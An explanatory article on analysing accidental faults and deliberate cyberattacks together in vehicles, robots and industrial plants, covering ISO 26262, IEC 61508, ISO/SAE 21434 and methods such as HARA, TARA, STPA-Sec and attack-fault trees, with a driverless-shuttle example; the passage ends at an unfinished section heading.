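# Handling cyber incidents in AI-controlled vehicles, robots and industrial systems together with functional safety (ISO 26262 and IEC 61508)

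## What are functional safety, cybersecurity and a learned component?

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its electrical, electronic and programmable systems working correctly or failing safely. Cybersecurity protects those systems from deliberate interference. Engineers developed the two disciplines separately, with different standards and vocabularies. Cars, robots and chemical plants now need both, because an attacker who reaches a brake controller or a shut-off valve over a network can cause the same injuries as a broken part. Many of these machines also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects people in camera images.

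A car may fail to brake for a pedestrian because a chip in the brake controller failed, because an intruder sent the controller false messages, or because the neural network that detects people missed the pedestrian even though every part of the car was working. The danger to the pedestrian is the same in each case, but the causes fall under different standards, and engineers look for them with different methods.

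### How functional safety works

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is a functional safety standard that applies in any industry. Other bodies adapt it to their own sectors, and ISO 26262 is the adaptation for road vehicles.

In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) uses an electric motor that can overheat to show what counts as functional safety. A thermal sensor that cuts the power in time counts because it has to operate at the right moment. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it doesn't count because it is passive.

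A hazard is a potential source of harm. A safety function is an action a system takes to reach or keep a safe state, which is an operating condition without unreasonable risk. The guide's main example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Engineers first work out what the safety function has to do. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the system must cut the motor's power and apply a brake so that the blade stops within one second. Engineers then work out how dependable the function has to be, which depends on how severe the injury could be, from a bruise to an amputated hand, and how often an operator lifts the cover, from less than once a month to many times a day. The worse the injury and the more frequent the exposure, the more dependable the function must be. Safety engineers call this whole step hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA.

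The safety function here includes the switch on the cover, the circuit, the motor and the brake, since a fault in any of them can leave the blade turning. These faults can be random hardware failures or systematic failures. A random hardware failure is a physical breakdown, such as a cracked solder joint, and engineers can estimate how often it happens and add a spare. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can remove it. This is the IEC 61508 definition, as reproduced in Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, as the guidelines in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) confirm. Adding a second copy of the same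 program does not protect against these faults, because the copy contains the same mistake.

Even two separate devices can fail together. The vocabulary part of the same standard (ISO, 2018) gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors. If the readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state. If a failure shifts both readings in the same way, the difference stays under 5 °C and the system keeps running on two wrong values. ISO calls this a common mode failure, a special case of common cause failure, in which one event disables several parts.

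Safety functions must also act within a time limit. ISO 26262, as quoted by the Korean blogger lazyju (2022) in *자동차 기능안전 주요 용어* ("Key terms of automotive functional safety"), defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from when a fault occurs to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. If an unwanted steering command would carry a car out of its lane in half a second, the system has less than half a second to detect the fault and react. No human responder to a cyber incident works that fast, so protection in the first moments has to be automatic.

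### ASIL: integrity levels for road vehicles

An integrity level sets how rigorous the engineering of a safety function must be. ISO 26262 has four, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the strictest. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, applied the scheme to driver-assistance systems on a generic 40-foot city bus, and their report for the US Federal Transit Administration shows how it works. Engineers combine each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the resulting event on three scales:

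- **Severity** runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, through S2, severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, to S3, injuries that are fatal or may be.
- **Exposure** runs from E1, very low probability, to E4, high probability. It concerns how often the vehicle is in the situation, and the likelihood of the fault itself plays no part.
- **Controllability** runs from C1, simply controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. It covers what the driver, passengers or bystanders can do to avoid the harm.

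Each scale also has a class 0, for no injuries, an incredible situation or an event that people can generally control. The standard gives the result as a matrix, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives "QM", for quality management, and the ISO 26262 process does not apply. Of the 36 combinations, only S3 with E4 and C3 reaches ASIL D.

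The same malfunction can therefore get different levels in different systems. Becker and colleagues rated excessive propulsion ASIL C for adaptive cruise control, where the bus could hit a pedestrian at over 30 mph. They rated it ASIL A for an automated parking system, because at low speed injuries would be less severe and the operator has more time to react. None of the nine systems they studied reached ASIL D.

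One reason was that Becker and colleagues assumed a trained professional driver, who can avert some events that an average motorist could not. This can improve the controllability class from C3 to C2, which lowers the result from ASIL D to ASIL C for a potentially fatal event in a common situation. They warn that the benefit may disappear at automation Levels 4 and 5, where there may be no trained operator on board. A self-driving vehicle therefore tends to need stricter engineering for the same malfunction.

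The ratings also leave room for judgement. Vehicles in general have low exposure to driving over railway tracks, but a bus whose route crosses a railway does it all day. Becker and colleagues found no guidance in ISO 26262 on rating such a case.

Every event with an ASIL leads to at least one safety goal, and the detailed requirements take their level from that goal. In ISO's airbag example, the hazard is that the airbag inflates by mistake, and the goal is that it inflates only in a crash that requires it. A design could meet the goal with two independent accelerometers, mounted along different axes, and two independent firing circuits that must both close before the airbag inflates.

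### SIL: integrity levels by probability of failure

IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, and ties each to a probability of dangerous failure. It does not prescribe one method for choosing the level. The measure of failure depends on how often the machine needs the safety function. Low demand means at most one demand a year, according to a summary of the levels by Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. A typical example is an emergency shutdown that a plant rarely needs, and the measure is the probability that it fails when needed. Other functions operate continuously. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives the burner control of a furnace and the speed control of a machine as examples. For these, the measure is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Each range in the table includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one.

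| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL 3 shutdown function must fail dangerously less than once in 1,000 demands. A SIL 3 function in continuous use must average more than 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years, between dangerous failures. The two columns roughly agree, because a year has 8,760 hours, close to 10⁴, so a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is a chance of about 10⁻³ per year.

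These numbers suit random hardware failures. For systematic failures, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability. It prescribes development methods instead, and a manufacturer that meets all the standard's requirements can claim the target figure for a function. For software, a SIL therefore depends mostly on evidence about how people specified, wrote and tested the program. The ASILs in ISO 26262 also mainly concern systematic faults, with separate numerical targets for random hardware failures. ISO gives this as the main reason for naming its levels differently.

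### The security side: TARA and security levels

Security engineers in the car industry work from ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Their counterpart to the HARA is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which uses the standard's terms. An asset is anything of value that an attack could compromise, such as the software of a brake controller. A damage scenario is the harm to a road user that would follow, such as a car braking hard on a motorway for no reason. A threat scenario is the potential cause of that harm, such as someone replacing the software with an altered version. An attack path is the series of deliberate steps that leads to the threat scenario, perhaps through the diagnostic socket that workshops use. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as a controller that accepts new software without checking who issued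 it.

Engineers then rate the damage's impact and the attack feasibility, which is how easily someone could carry out the attack path. This analysis has no equivalent of Omron's failure rates.

Engineers can't count future attackers the way they count failed parts, so they rate an attack's feasibility by what it would require. UL's *Threat Analyses and Risk Assessment in Practice* lists five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment and window of opportunity. The risk value of a threat scenario combines impact with feasibility, and UL multiplies the two.

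This leaves more freedom than the ASIL matrix does. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against ISO/SAE 21434, note that the standard gives recommendations for the two ratings but does not specify exactly how to determine them, so two competent teams can arrive at different risk values for the same car. The values also go out of date, because a published tool can make an attack that took an expert months possible in an afternoon. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore includes monitoring and vulnerability management until security support for the product ends.

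ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary. Binding rules for vehicles come from UN Regulation No. 155, whose requirements map closely to the standard, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. In ISO/SAE 21434, an "incident" is a situation in the field that can involve the exploitation of a vulnerability. The term thus covers events in which an attacker has affected a system or may have done so, but not a vulnerability that nobody has yet used.

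Industrial plants use a different series, IEC 62443, which starts from the layout of the control network. Engineers divide the network into zones, groups of equipment with the same security requirements, and conduits, the communication paths between zones. The emergency shutdown system might form one zone and the operators' workstations another, with a single guarded link as the conduit. Each zone and conduit then gets a target security level (SL), according to the kind of attacker it has to withstand:

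- **SL 1:** casual or accidental misuse.
- **SL 2:** deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- **SL 3:** deliberate attack by sophisticated means, with moderate resources and motivation and specific knowledge of control systems.
- **SL 4:** the same, with extensive resources and high motivation.

A SIL limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, while a security level describes the attacker that the protections should withstand. Both scales run from 1 to 4, so they are easily confused, but no formula converts one into the other. A shutdown controller can meet SIL 3 and still accept a new program from anyone on its network. Its failure rate of less than one in 1,000 demands applies to breakdowns, not to cases where someone first disables the controller and then causes the emergency.

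### Learned components and ISO 21448

Programmers write conventional software as rules that follow from a specification. For a learned component, developers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit those examples. For a pedestrian detector, the examples are images in which people have marked the pedestrians. The developers don't write a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody could write a complete one.

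A learned component can be wrong even when nothing is broken. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards document, India's edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, a model is only as good as its data, and it is incorrect for important cases that the data leave out. More data can make this worse, because common cases may outweigh rare ones that are just as real. For example, a detector's training images might contain almost nobody pushing a bicycle across a road at night. When such a person appears, the detector may report an empty road even though the camera works, the processor calculates correctly and the parameters are exactly those that training produced.

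The error resembles a systematic failure because it has a definite cause and every copy of the model shares it. Engineers usually fix a systematic failure by comparing the program with its specification and correcting the difference, but here no specification exists that would show the mistake. If the model keeps learning in use, its behaviour also drifts away from what engineers tested.

ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it works as designed. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards in road vehicles from functions that work as built but are not good enough. Such hazards are older than neural networks (a radar can confuse a bridge with an obstacle, for example), but learned components have made them far more common. According to *Differences and Synergies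 Between Functional Safety, SOTIF, and Cybersecurity*, an article from a maker of software-checking tools, developers who follow ISO 21448 reduce the effect of known harmful scenarios and try to minimise the number of unknown ones. The unknown scenarios are harder to deal with because no finite amount of testing can show that none remain.

The table compares the main standards. ISO/IEC TR 5469 and, for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 supplement them with guidance on learned components.

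| Standard | Domain | Subject | Accidental faults | Insufficient performance | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | All industries, including robots and plants | Functional safety | Yes | Only as an error in the specification | Hazard analysis must consider it; protective measures are out of scope |
| IEC 61511 | Process plants | Functional safety of shutdown and similar systems | Yes | Only as an error in the specification | Requires a security risk assessment since the 2016 edition |
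| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Functional safety | Yes | No | No, apart from coordination with security engineers |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Safety of the intended functionality | No | Yes | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Road vehicles | Cybersecurity engineering | No | No | Yes |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems | Cybersecurity | Only accidental misuse | No | Yes |

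## How are accidental faults and deliberate attacks analysed together?

### Why a failure rate does not describe an attacker

Engineers often give a safety function two channels, so that if one fails the other can still act. For example, a plant may have two shut-off valves in the same pipe, either of which can stop the flow. Each valve fails dangerously at a rate λ. A stuck valve looks the same as a working one until somebody tries to close it, so staff test both valves every T hours. At time t after a test, the chance that a given valve has stuck is about λt, which averages λT/2 over the interval. The chance that both have stuck independently is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3.

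The figure for two valves is too optimistic, because it leaves out common cause failures, such as the same dirt clogging both. Reliability engineers allow for these with the beta factor, β, which is the share of failures that have a common cause. They split the failure rate into an independent part, (1−β)λ, and a common part, βλ. exida, a firm that certifies safety equipment, gives a simplified formula for two channels of which one is enough:

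PFDavg ≈ ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, the measure used to define the low-demand SILs. The table assumes one failure per million hours (λ = 10⁻⁶) and one test a year (T = 8,760 hours). The last column gives the SIL band based on PFDavg alone.

| β | Both fail independently | Common cause | PFDavg | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6×10⁻⁵ | 0 | 2.6×10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |
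| 0.05 | 2.3×10⁻⁵ | 2.2×10⁻⁴ | 2.4×10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| 0.12 | 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 5.3×10⁻⁴ | 5.5×10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.4×10⁻³ | 4.4×10⁻³ | SIL 2 |

At β = 0.05, common causes already account for nine tenths of the total. At β = 1, the result is the same as for a single valve. To estimate β in practice, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They suggest 12% for shutdown valves and between 11% and 20% across all the equipment they studied, compared with 5% to 7% in an existing handbook. Earlier predictions for redundant systems may therefore have been too optimistic, even before considering attacks.

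Setting β = 1 in the formula accounts for an intruder disabling both valves together, but it underestimates how often the intruder could do so. The formula still contains λ, which comes from counting valves that broke, so it predicts that the valves will fail in about one emergency in 228. An intruder who can hold both valves open at will can make them fail in every emergency they choose.

Adding a separate rate for attacks would not help much. Bishop (2015) wrote in *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that the likelihood of deliberate events is variable and hard to quantify, and that new forms of attack on the same system keep appearing. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) cites an attack in Lodz that derailed four trams and injured 12 people. No one can use that event to estimate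 a yearly rate of attacks on another city's trams, let alone on a chemical plant.

### The hazard and threat analyses of a driverless shuttle

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries passengers through a city centre at up to 30 km/h. A learned component, the detector, finds pedestrians in the camera images, and the driving computer brakes for them. A separate radar unit applies the emergency brake if something is too close ahead. The ratings and probabilities in this example are illustrative.

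The HARA starts from a malfunction in which the shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian in its path. A collision at 30 km/h can kill, so the severity is S3. Pedestrians cross in front of the shuttle on nearly every trip, so the exposure is E4. There is no driver, and the pedestrian may have no time to jump aside, so the controllability is C3. The three class numbers add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. The safety goal is that the shuttle brakes in time for any person in its path. If someone steps out 20 metres ahead and the shuttle brakes at 5 m/s², it needs about 7 metres to stop. The other 13 metres leave about 1.5 seconds to detect the person and react.

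Strictly, this HARA covers only a broken camera or a crashed program. A detector that works as built but still misses the person falls under ISO 21448. The harm and the street are the same in both cases, so the engineers can reuse most of the work. They also assume that camera and radar rarely fail together.

Security engineers then do the TARA for tampering with the detector. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes the activities in ISO/SAE 21434, and on the shuttle they might go as follows:

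1. **Asset.** The detector's trained parameters, which nobody should be able to alter without permission.
2. **Impact.** The damage scenario is a collision with a pedestrian. Engineers rate it for safety, financial, operational and privacy impact, each from negligible to severe. The safety impact is severe.
3. **Threat scenario.** Someone replaces the parameters with altered ones, and the detector stops reporting people.
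4. **Attack paths.** An attacker could break into the operator's update server and send the parameters over the air, or enter the depot and plug a laptop into the diagnostic socket.
5. **Feasibility.** The server attack takes months and several experts, so its feasibility is low. The depot attack takes one expert with ordinary equipment and a few minutes alone with the shuttle, so it is medium.
6. **Risk value.** When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, one option in the standard is to take the highest feasibility, here medium. The operator's matrix turns severe impact and medium feasibility into a risk value of 4 out of 5.
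7. **Treatment.** The engineers decide to reduce the risk. The detector will accept only parameters with a valid digital signature, and the socket gets a lock.

An attacker could also fool the camera with a printed pattern instead of changing the software, as researchers have demonstrated on other detectors. This would be another threat scenario that leads to the same damage.

Much of the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) depends on the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers at Bosch proposed deriving the TARA from the HARA, and *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* (2022) follows them by requiring a safety analysis first. But some results of the TARA also need to be fed back into the HARA.

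| Result | Direction | Use on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event and severity | HARA to TARA | "Hits a pedestrian", S3, becomes a damage scenario with severe safety impact |
| Time limit | HARA to TARA | An attack that delays detection by more than a second and a half is enough |
| Assumed independence | HARA to TARA | Security engineers look for an entry point that reaches both camera and radar |
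| Shared attack path | TARA to HARA | The diagnostic socket reaches both, so safety engineers cannot treat them as independent |
| New malfunction | TARA to HARA | Invented pedestrians could make the shuttle brake hard and throw standing passengers |
| Security measure | TARA to HARA | If signature checks slow the detector, they use up part of the time limit |

The TARA should not use the exposure class. If the shuttle takes a certain diversion less than once a year, failing to detect a pedestrian there would be rated E1 and only ASIL A, because the fault and the diversion rarely coincide by chance. But an attacker can wait until the shuttle takes the diversion. The ASIL includes exposure, so it is a poor guide to which threats matter. Severity is rated separately from exposure, so the TARA can still use it.

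The exchange also has to continue after the shuttle goes into service. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) draws on projects and discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. It found that UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to keep the risk assessment current, but that ISO/SAE 21434 mentions updating threat scenarios only in a side note. If a tool for opening the diagnostic socket appears online, the attack feasibility rises to high and the risk value to 5. The HARA's severity rating stays the same, but its independence assumption becomes much weaker.

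### Threats rated within the hazard analysis

SAHARA, short for security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment, adds security threats to the HARA that carmakers already do. It combines the HARA with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015, *SAHARA*).

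In Chockalingam and colleagues' method, engineers first do the HARA in the usual way, up to the safety goals. They then use STRIDE to model the attacks and rate each threat for the resources and know-how it requires and for its criticality. These three ratings give a security level, which is unrelated to the security levels of IEC 62443. Any threat with a criticality above 2 may violate a safety goal, so it goes on to the safety analysis.

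On the shuttle, tampering with the detector would get a criticality of 3 and go to the safety engineers. So would a denial-of-service attack, such as flooding the vehicle's network so that detections arrive too late. Theft of camera recordings is information disclosure and injures nobody, so it would stay with the security engineers. SAHARA therefore works well for identifying which threats need the safety engineers' attention, but it is less useful for deciding what to do next. *strideSEA* (2025) points out that SAHARA's impact analysis is qualitative and does not lead to a recommendation of security controls.

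FMVEA (failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis) extends an older technique in which engineers take one component at a time and list in a table how it can fail and what happens as a result. In FMVEA, they also list in the same table how an attacker can misuse the component. For a fault, engineers rate the probability of failure. For an attack, they add up ratings for the attacker's motivation and capabilities and the system's reachability and unusualness. In both cases, they multiply the result by severity to get the risk number.

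Suppose engineers rate an attack on the detector 2, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 7, and rate a broken camera 3. Multiplying 7 and 3 by a severity of 4 gives risk numbers of 28 and 12. The team can use these numbers to decide what to look at first, but not to conclude that the attack is more than twice as likely, because the 7 is a sum of judgements and the 3 can be based on failure statistics.

SAHARA and FMVEA can also both miss weaknesses that components share. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) classes both as component-based, unlike methods that start at a higher level and focus more on how components interact. An FMVEA table would have a row for the detector and a row for the radar unit, each with its own attack, but nothing in the table would prompt an analyst to notice that the same socket serves both.

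### Unsafe control actions, whatever their cause

STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) starts from the commands that control a system. It is based on the premise that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists the four steps of the method. Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis, including the losses and hazards to prevent. They then draw the control structure, with its commands and feedback. Next, they identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Finally, they work out the loss scenarios, which are the causes of each unsafe action.

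A command can be unsafe in four ways. It may be missing, come when it should not, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon. STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson introduced in 2013, keeps this procedure and adds deliberate causes. The table applies it to the shuttle's brake command.

| Brake command | Accidental fault | Model error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, with a person ahead | The camera breaks | The detector misses the person | Someone alters the detector |
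| Given on an empty road | A short circuit triggers the brake | The detector takes a shadow for a person | Someone sends false brake messages |
| Too late | The processor overheats and slows down | The detector recognises the person only at close range | Someone floods the vehicle's network |
| Stops too soon | A connector works loose | The detector loses a person who bends down | Someone sends a release command |

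The hazard in each row is the same whatever the cause, and the first protection is often the same too. If the radar unit brakes whenever the driving computer fails to, it protects against all three causes in the first row, unless an attacker can also reach the radar. Analysts can work this out without knowing the probability of an attack. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* describes STPA-Sec as focusing on controlling vulnerabilities instead of avoiding threats.

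The control structure can also reveal problems that no component table lists. Suppose the radar unit often mistakes manhole covers for obstacles, so the designers let the driving computer cancel a radar stop when the camera shows a clear road. Camera, radar and computer all work as designed. But if the camera's detector misses a pedestrian, the computer now cancels the radar's emergency stop as well, and an attacker needs to alter only that detector to defeat both channels.

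STPA-Sec does not rank risks, and its control diagram is abstract. For example, the diagram shows that the driving computer commands the brake, but not which cable or radio link carries the command. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) reports several limitations found when applying the method to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. Later variants try to address such limitations. STPA-SafeSec links the abstract control structure to the physical components. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) follows data as well as commands, with a vehicle's digital key as its example.

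In *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) present the variant that fits the car standards most closely. They add the vehicle's outside interfaces to the component diagram and draw a tree for each loss scenario that includes both faults and attack paths. They then rate the events at the root of each tree with one risk matrix and map the result to an ASIL for ISO 26262 and to a security risk level for ISO/SAE 21434. This fills the ranking gap, but it again puts faults and attacks on a common scale, although statistics exist only for faults.

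### Combined attack and fault trees

A fault tree starts from an undesired event and works down to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. Attack trees use the same gates for the steps of an attack. A combined tree for the shuttle could look like this:

- **The shuttle hits a pedestrian:** the camera channel fails AND the radar brake fails.
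- **The camera channel fails:** the camera breaks OR the detector misses the person OR someone alters the detector.
- **The radar brake fails:** the radar unit breaks OR someone alters its software.

Analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that lead to the fault tree's top event. Chockalingam and colleagues describe extended component fault trees, which provide one way to score these sets. A cut set with only accidental events gets a probability, one with only attacks gets a rating, and a mixed one gets both. For example, the detector might miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the radar brake might be out of order one time in 1,000.

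| Cut set | Score |
|---|---|
| The detector misses the person, and the radar unit is broken | 10⁻⁶ per pedestrian |
| Someone alters the detector, and the radar unit is broken | 10⁻³, medium |
| Someone alters both through the diagnostic socket | medium |

The attack on both channels is worse than the mixed case, since it takes about the same effort and does not need a broken radar. But no rule tells the analysts whether "medium" is worse than 10⁻⁶. For this reason, *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) rejects combining safety and security metrics into one. It offers a fast algorithm for Pareto analysis, which keeps every option that no other option beats on all measures. An attack that costs €1,000 and succeeds one time in 1,000 stays on the list, as does one that costs €50,000 and succeeds nine times in ten. An attack that costs €60,000 and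 succeeds half the time is removed, because the €50,000 attack costs less and succeeds more often.

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) states that OR gates are calculated differently in fault trees and attack trees. In a fault tree, if two independent faults have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the chance of at least one is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28. In an attack tree, the value is the larger of the two, 0.2, because analysts assume that the attacker picks the best option. A TARA follows the same logic when it takes the highest feasibility among several attack paths. By this reasoning, ordinary fault-tree software will give wrong results for the attack branches of a combined tree.

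Attack-fault trees in the narrower sense, which Kumar and Stoelinga introduced in 2017, can also express order, such as an attacker having to enter the depot before reaching the socket. Analysts assign resources and skills to each attack step and can compute how likely an attack is within a given budget. The tree cannot reveal a cause that nobody thought of. If the team has overlooked the rule that lets the camera cancel a radar stop, the tree has no branch for it and shows two protections when there is only one.

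Kolb and colleagues began with 4,997 publications and surveyed 14 formalisms for analysing safety and security together. They found that most simply extend or merge existing fault and attack trees, and that none has a new construct for the interaction between safety and security. Their running example is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people inside during a fire. Some formalisms can represent this with a NOT gate, but an analyst who learns only that "the house failed" can't see the conflict between the two goals. They conclude that the exact nature of the interaction is "still ill-understood".

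### Evidence that joint analysis finds more hazards

The newest work mostly adds models and tools. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) presents a model-based toolchain called SAFT-GT. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) uses copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions and set how strongly they depend on each other. The paper describes this as the first way to quantify the probabilistic dependence between safety and security in connected vehicles. A copula can describe dependence in much more detail than a single β, but it still needs a distribution for attacks as well as one for faults, and data on attacks are scarce.

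*Modeling Interdependent Cybersecurity Threats Using Bayesian Networks* (2025) addresses the scarcity of attack data in a case study of an infotainment system. A Bayesian network represents events as nodes, each with a table of probabilities that depend on other nodes. Analysts can revise the network as information arrives, but because few attacks have been recorded, they have to rely on expert judgement for many of the starting values.

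Older studies compare the methods directly. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) applied three joint methods to the same boat: STPA with STPA-Sec, FMVEA, and CHASSIS. In CHASSIS, analysts draw diagrams of misuse by faulty systems and attackers, then discuss the trade-offs. STPA with STPA-Sec and CHASSIS could take more time than FMVEA, but they helped the analysts identify more hazards. *Automotive Cybersecurity* summarises a comparison by Lee and colleagues of methods applied to over-the-air vehicle updates. In that comparison, the STPA-based method revealed hazards that CHASSIS did not and led to more effective requirements.

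Other results are less one-sided. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* cites a study of automatic braking in cars that compared STPA with three other hazard analysis techniques and found advantages and disadvantages in all of them. It also cites a study of mobile robots that found STPA better than bow-tie analysis, which diagrams the causes and consequences of one event, but still recommended using both. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) compared STPA-Sec with two security methods on a ship's ballast control. According to a summary by Li and colleagues, STRIDE gave a structured way to identify threats, and combining it with the other two methods made them more effective.

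These studies give only weak support to the claim that joint analysis finds more hazards than separate analysis. The boat and update studies compare joint methods with each other, the braking study compares safety methods, and the ship study compares ways of finding security risks. None compares a joint method with the carmaker's alternative, a HARA and a TARA whose teams exchange results.

Counting hazards is also a weak measure. No complete list exists to check against, and a longer list may contain duplicates or hazards hardly worth treating. Each study covers only one or two applications, and the analysts' skill may matter as much as the method. Li and colleagues tried their method on the emergency braking of their own experimental vehicle, which shows that it works in practice but not that other teams would get the same results. A better test would give several teams the same design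 with known flaws, such as the shuttle's shared socket. Some teams would use a joint method and others two linked analyses.

*From antagonisms to synergies*, a systematic review, found far more studies of how security affects safety than of the reverse, and little analysis of cases where the two support each other. The shuttle's diagnostic socket is an example of safety affecting security, because safety engineers want it for testing the brakes and an attacker could use it to gain access.

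### One merged analysis or two linked ones?

Some engineers conclude that a single analysis should cover both faults and attacks. Packt's *A unified versus integrated approach*, from a handbook on automotive security, describes a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) that includes hazards from malicious events, and a failure-mode analysis that includes malicious causes. The alternative is to keep two analyses and link them. IEC TR 63069, a technical report on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, addresses this choice. Its introduction, in SIST's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), gives the options as managing safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate". The report treats them as two domains with two risk assessments, which form part of a higher-level risk assessment, and it includes a trade-off analysis.

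Li and colleagues argue for merging the HARA and the TARA. Separate teams may duplicate work or hold conflicting information, use methods whose results are incompatible, and miss interactions between faults and attacks. On the shuttle, each team could finish a correct analysis without anyone noticing that the socket undermines the assumption of independence. A merged analysis also reveals conflicting requirements early. For example, complex encryption protects messages but adds delay, and the brake has only a second and a half to act. Some conflicts have no technical solution. *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls* (2025) deals with sets of vehicle safety and security requirements that are impossible to satisfy together. Someone then has to drop or change a requirement, and that person needs to see both the safety and the security side.

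One reason to keep the fault and attack analyses separate but linked is that they use different measures. The probability of a fault and the feasibility rating of an attack cannot be added together, and a merged risk number hides which of the two it is based on. If both analyses were in one document, engineers would also have to reopen the safety analysis whenever a new hacking tool appeared. Grimm and colleagues note that TARA results are sensitive and that companies have to decide which parts to share with suppliers. A merged document would show attack paths to everyone who needs the hazard list.

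*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which discusses the Chinese word for both safety and security, cites Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework. Johnson and Kelly observed that the safety and security communities also differ in processes, language and professional philosophy. They therefore propose keeping the two sets of activities relatively independent and synchronising them so that the right information passes between them. Security work can then invalidate a safety argument without becoming part of it.

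The disagreement comes partly from different views of what companies do now. Li and colleagues write that separate teams typically handle safety and security, and they want to bring them together. Help Net Security's opinion piece *Cybersecurity and the development of software-defined vehicles* describes many carmakers in which one team does both, treats security as a subset of safety and pays for it from the safety budget. It recommends separating them. Both descriptions may be accurate for different companies. The opinion piece is also about who holds the budget and the responsibility. A company could give security its own team and still have both teams use the same list of hazards.

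For the shuttle, the arguments for joint and separate analysis apply mostly to different steps. Both teams need the same control diagram, unsafe brake commands and severity ratings, because separate versions could contradict each other. Probabilities, feasibility ratings and attack paths can stay separate, provided that each team tells the other when an assumption no longer holds. This is close to two linked analyses with a common first half. It works only if the teams actually exchange this information, and *Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety* (2025) criticises IEC TR 63069 for recommending coordination without adequately indicating specific ways to do it.

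## What do the standards require the two teams to do together?

The standards require little direct cooperation between safety and security engineers. A carmaker must set up communication between the two teams, and a plant's safety engineers must consider attacks in their hazard analysis. Most of the detail about who shares what with whom is in non-binding notes, examples and annexes.

### How to tell a requirement from a recommendation

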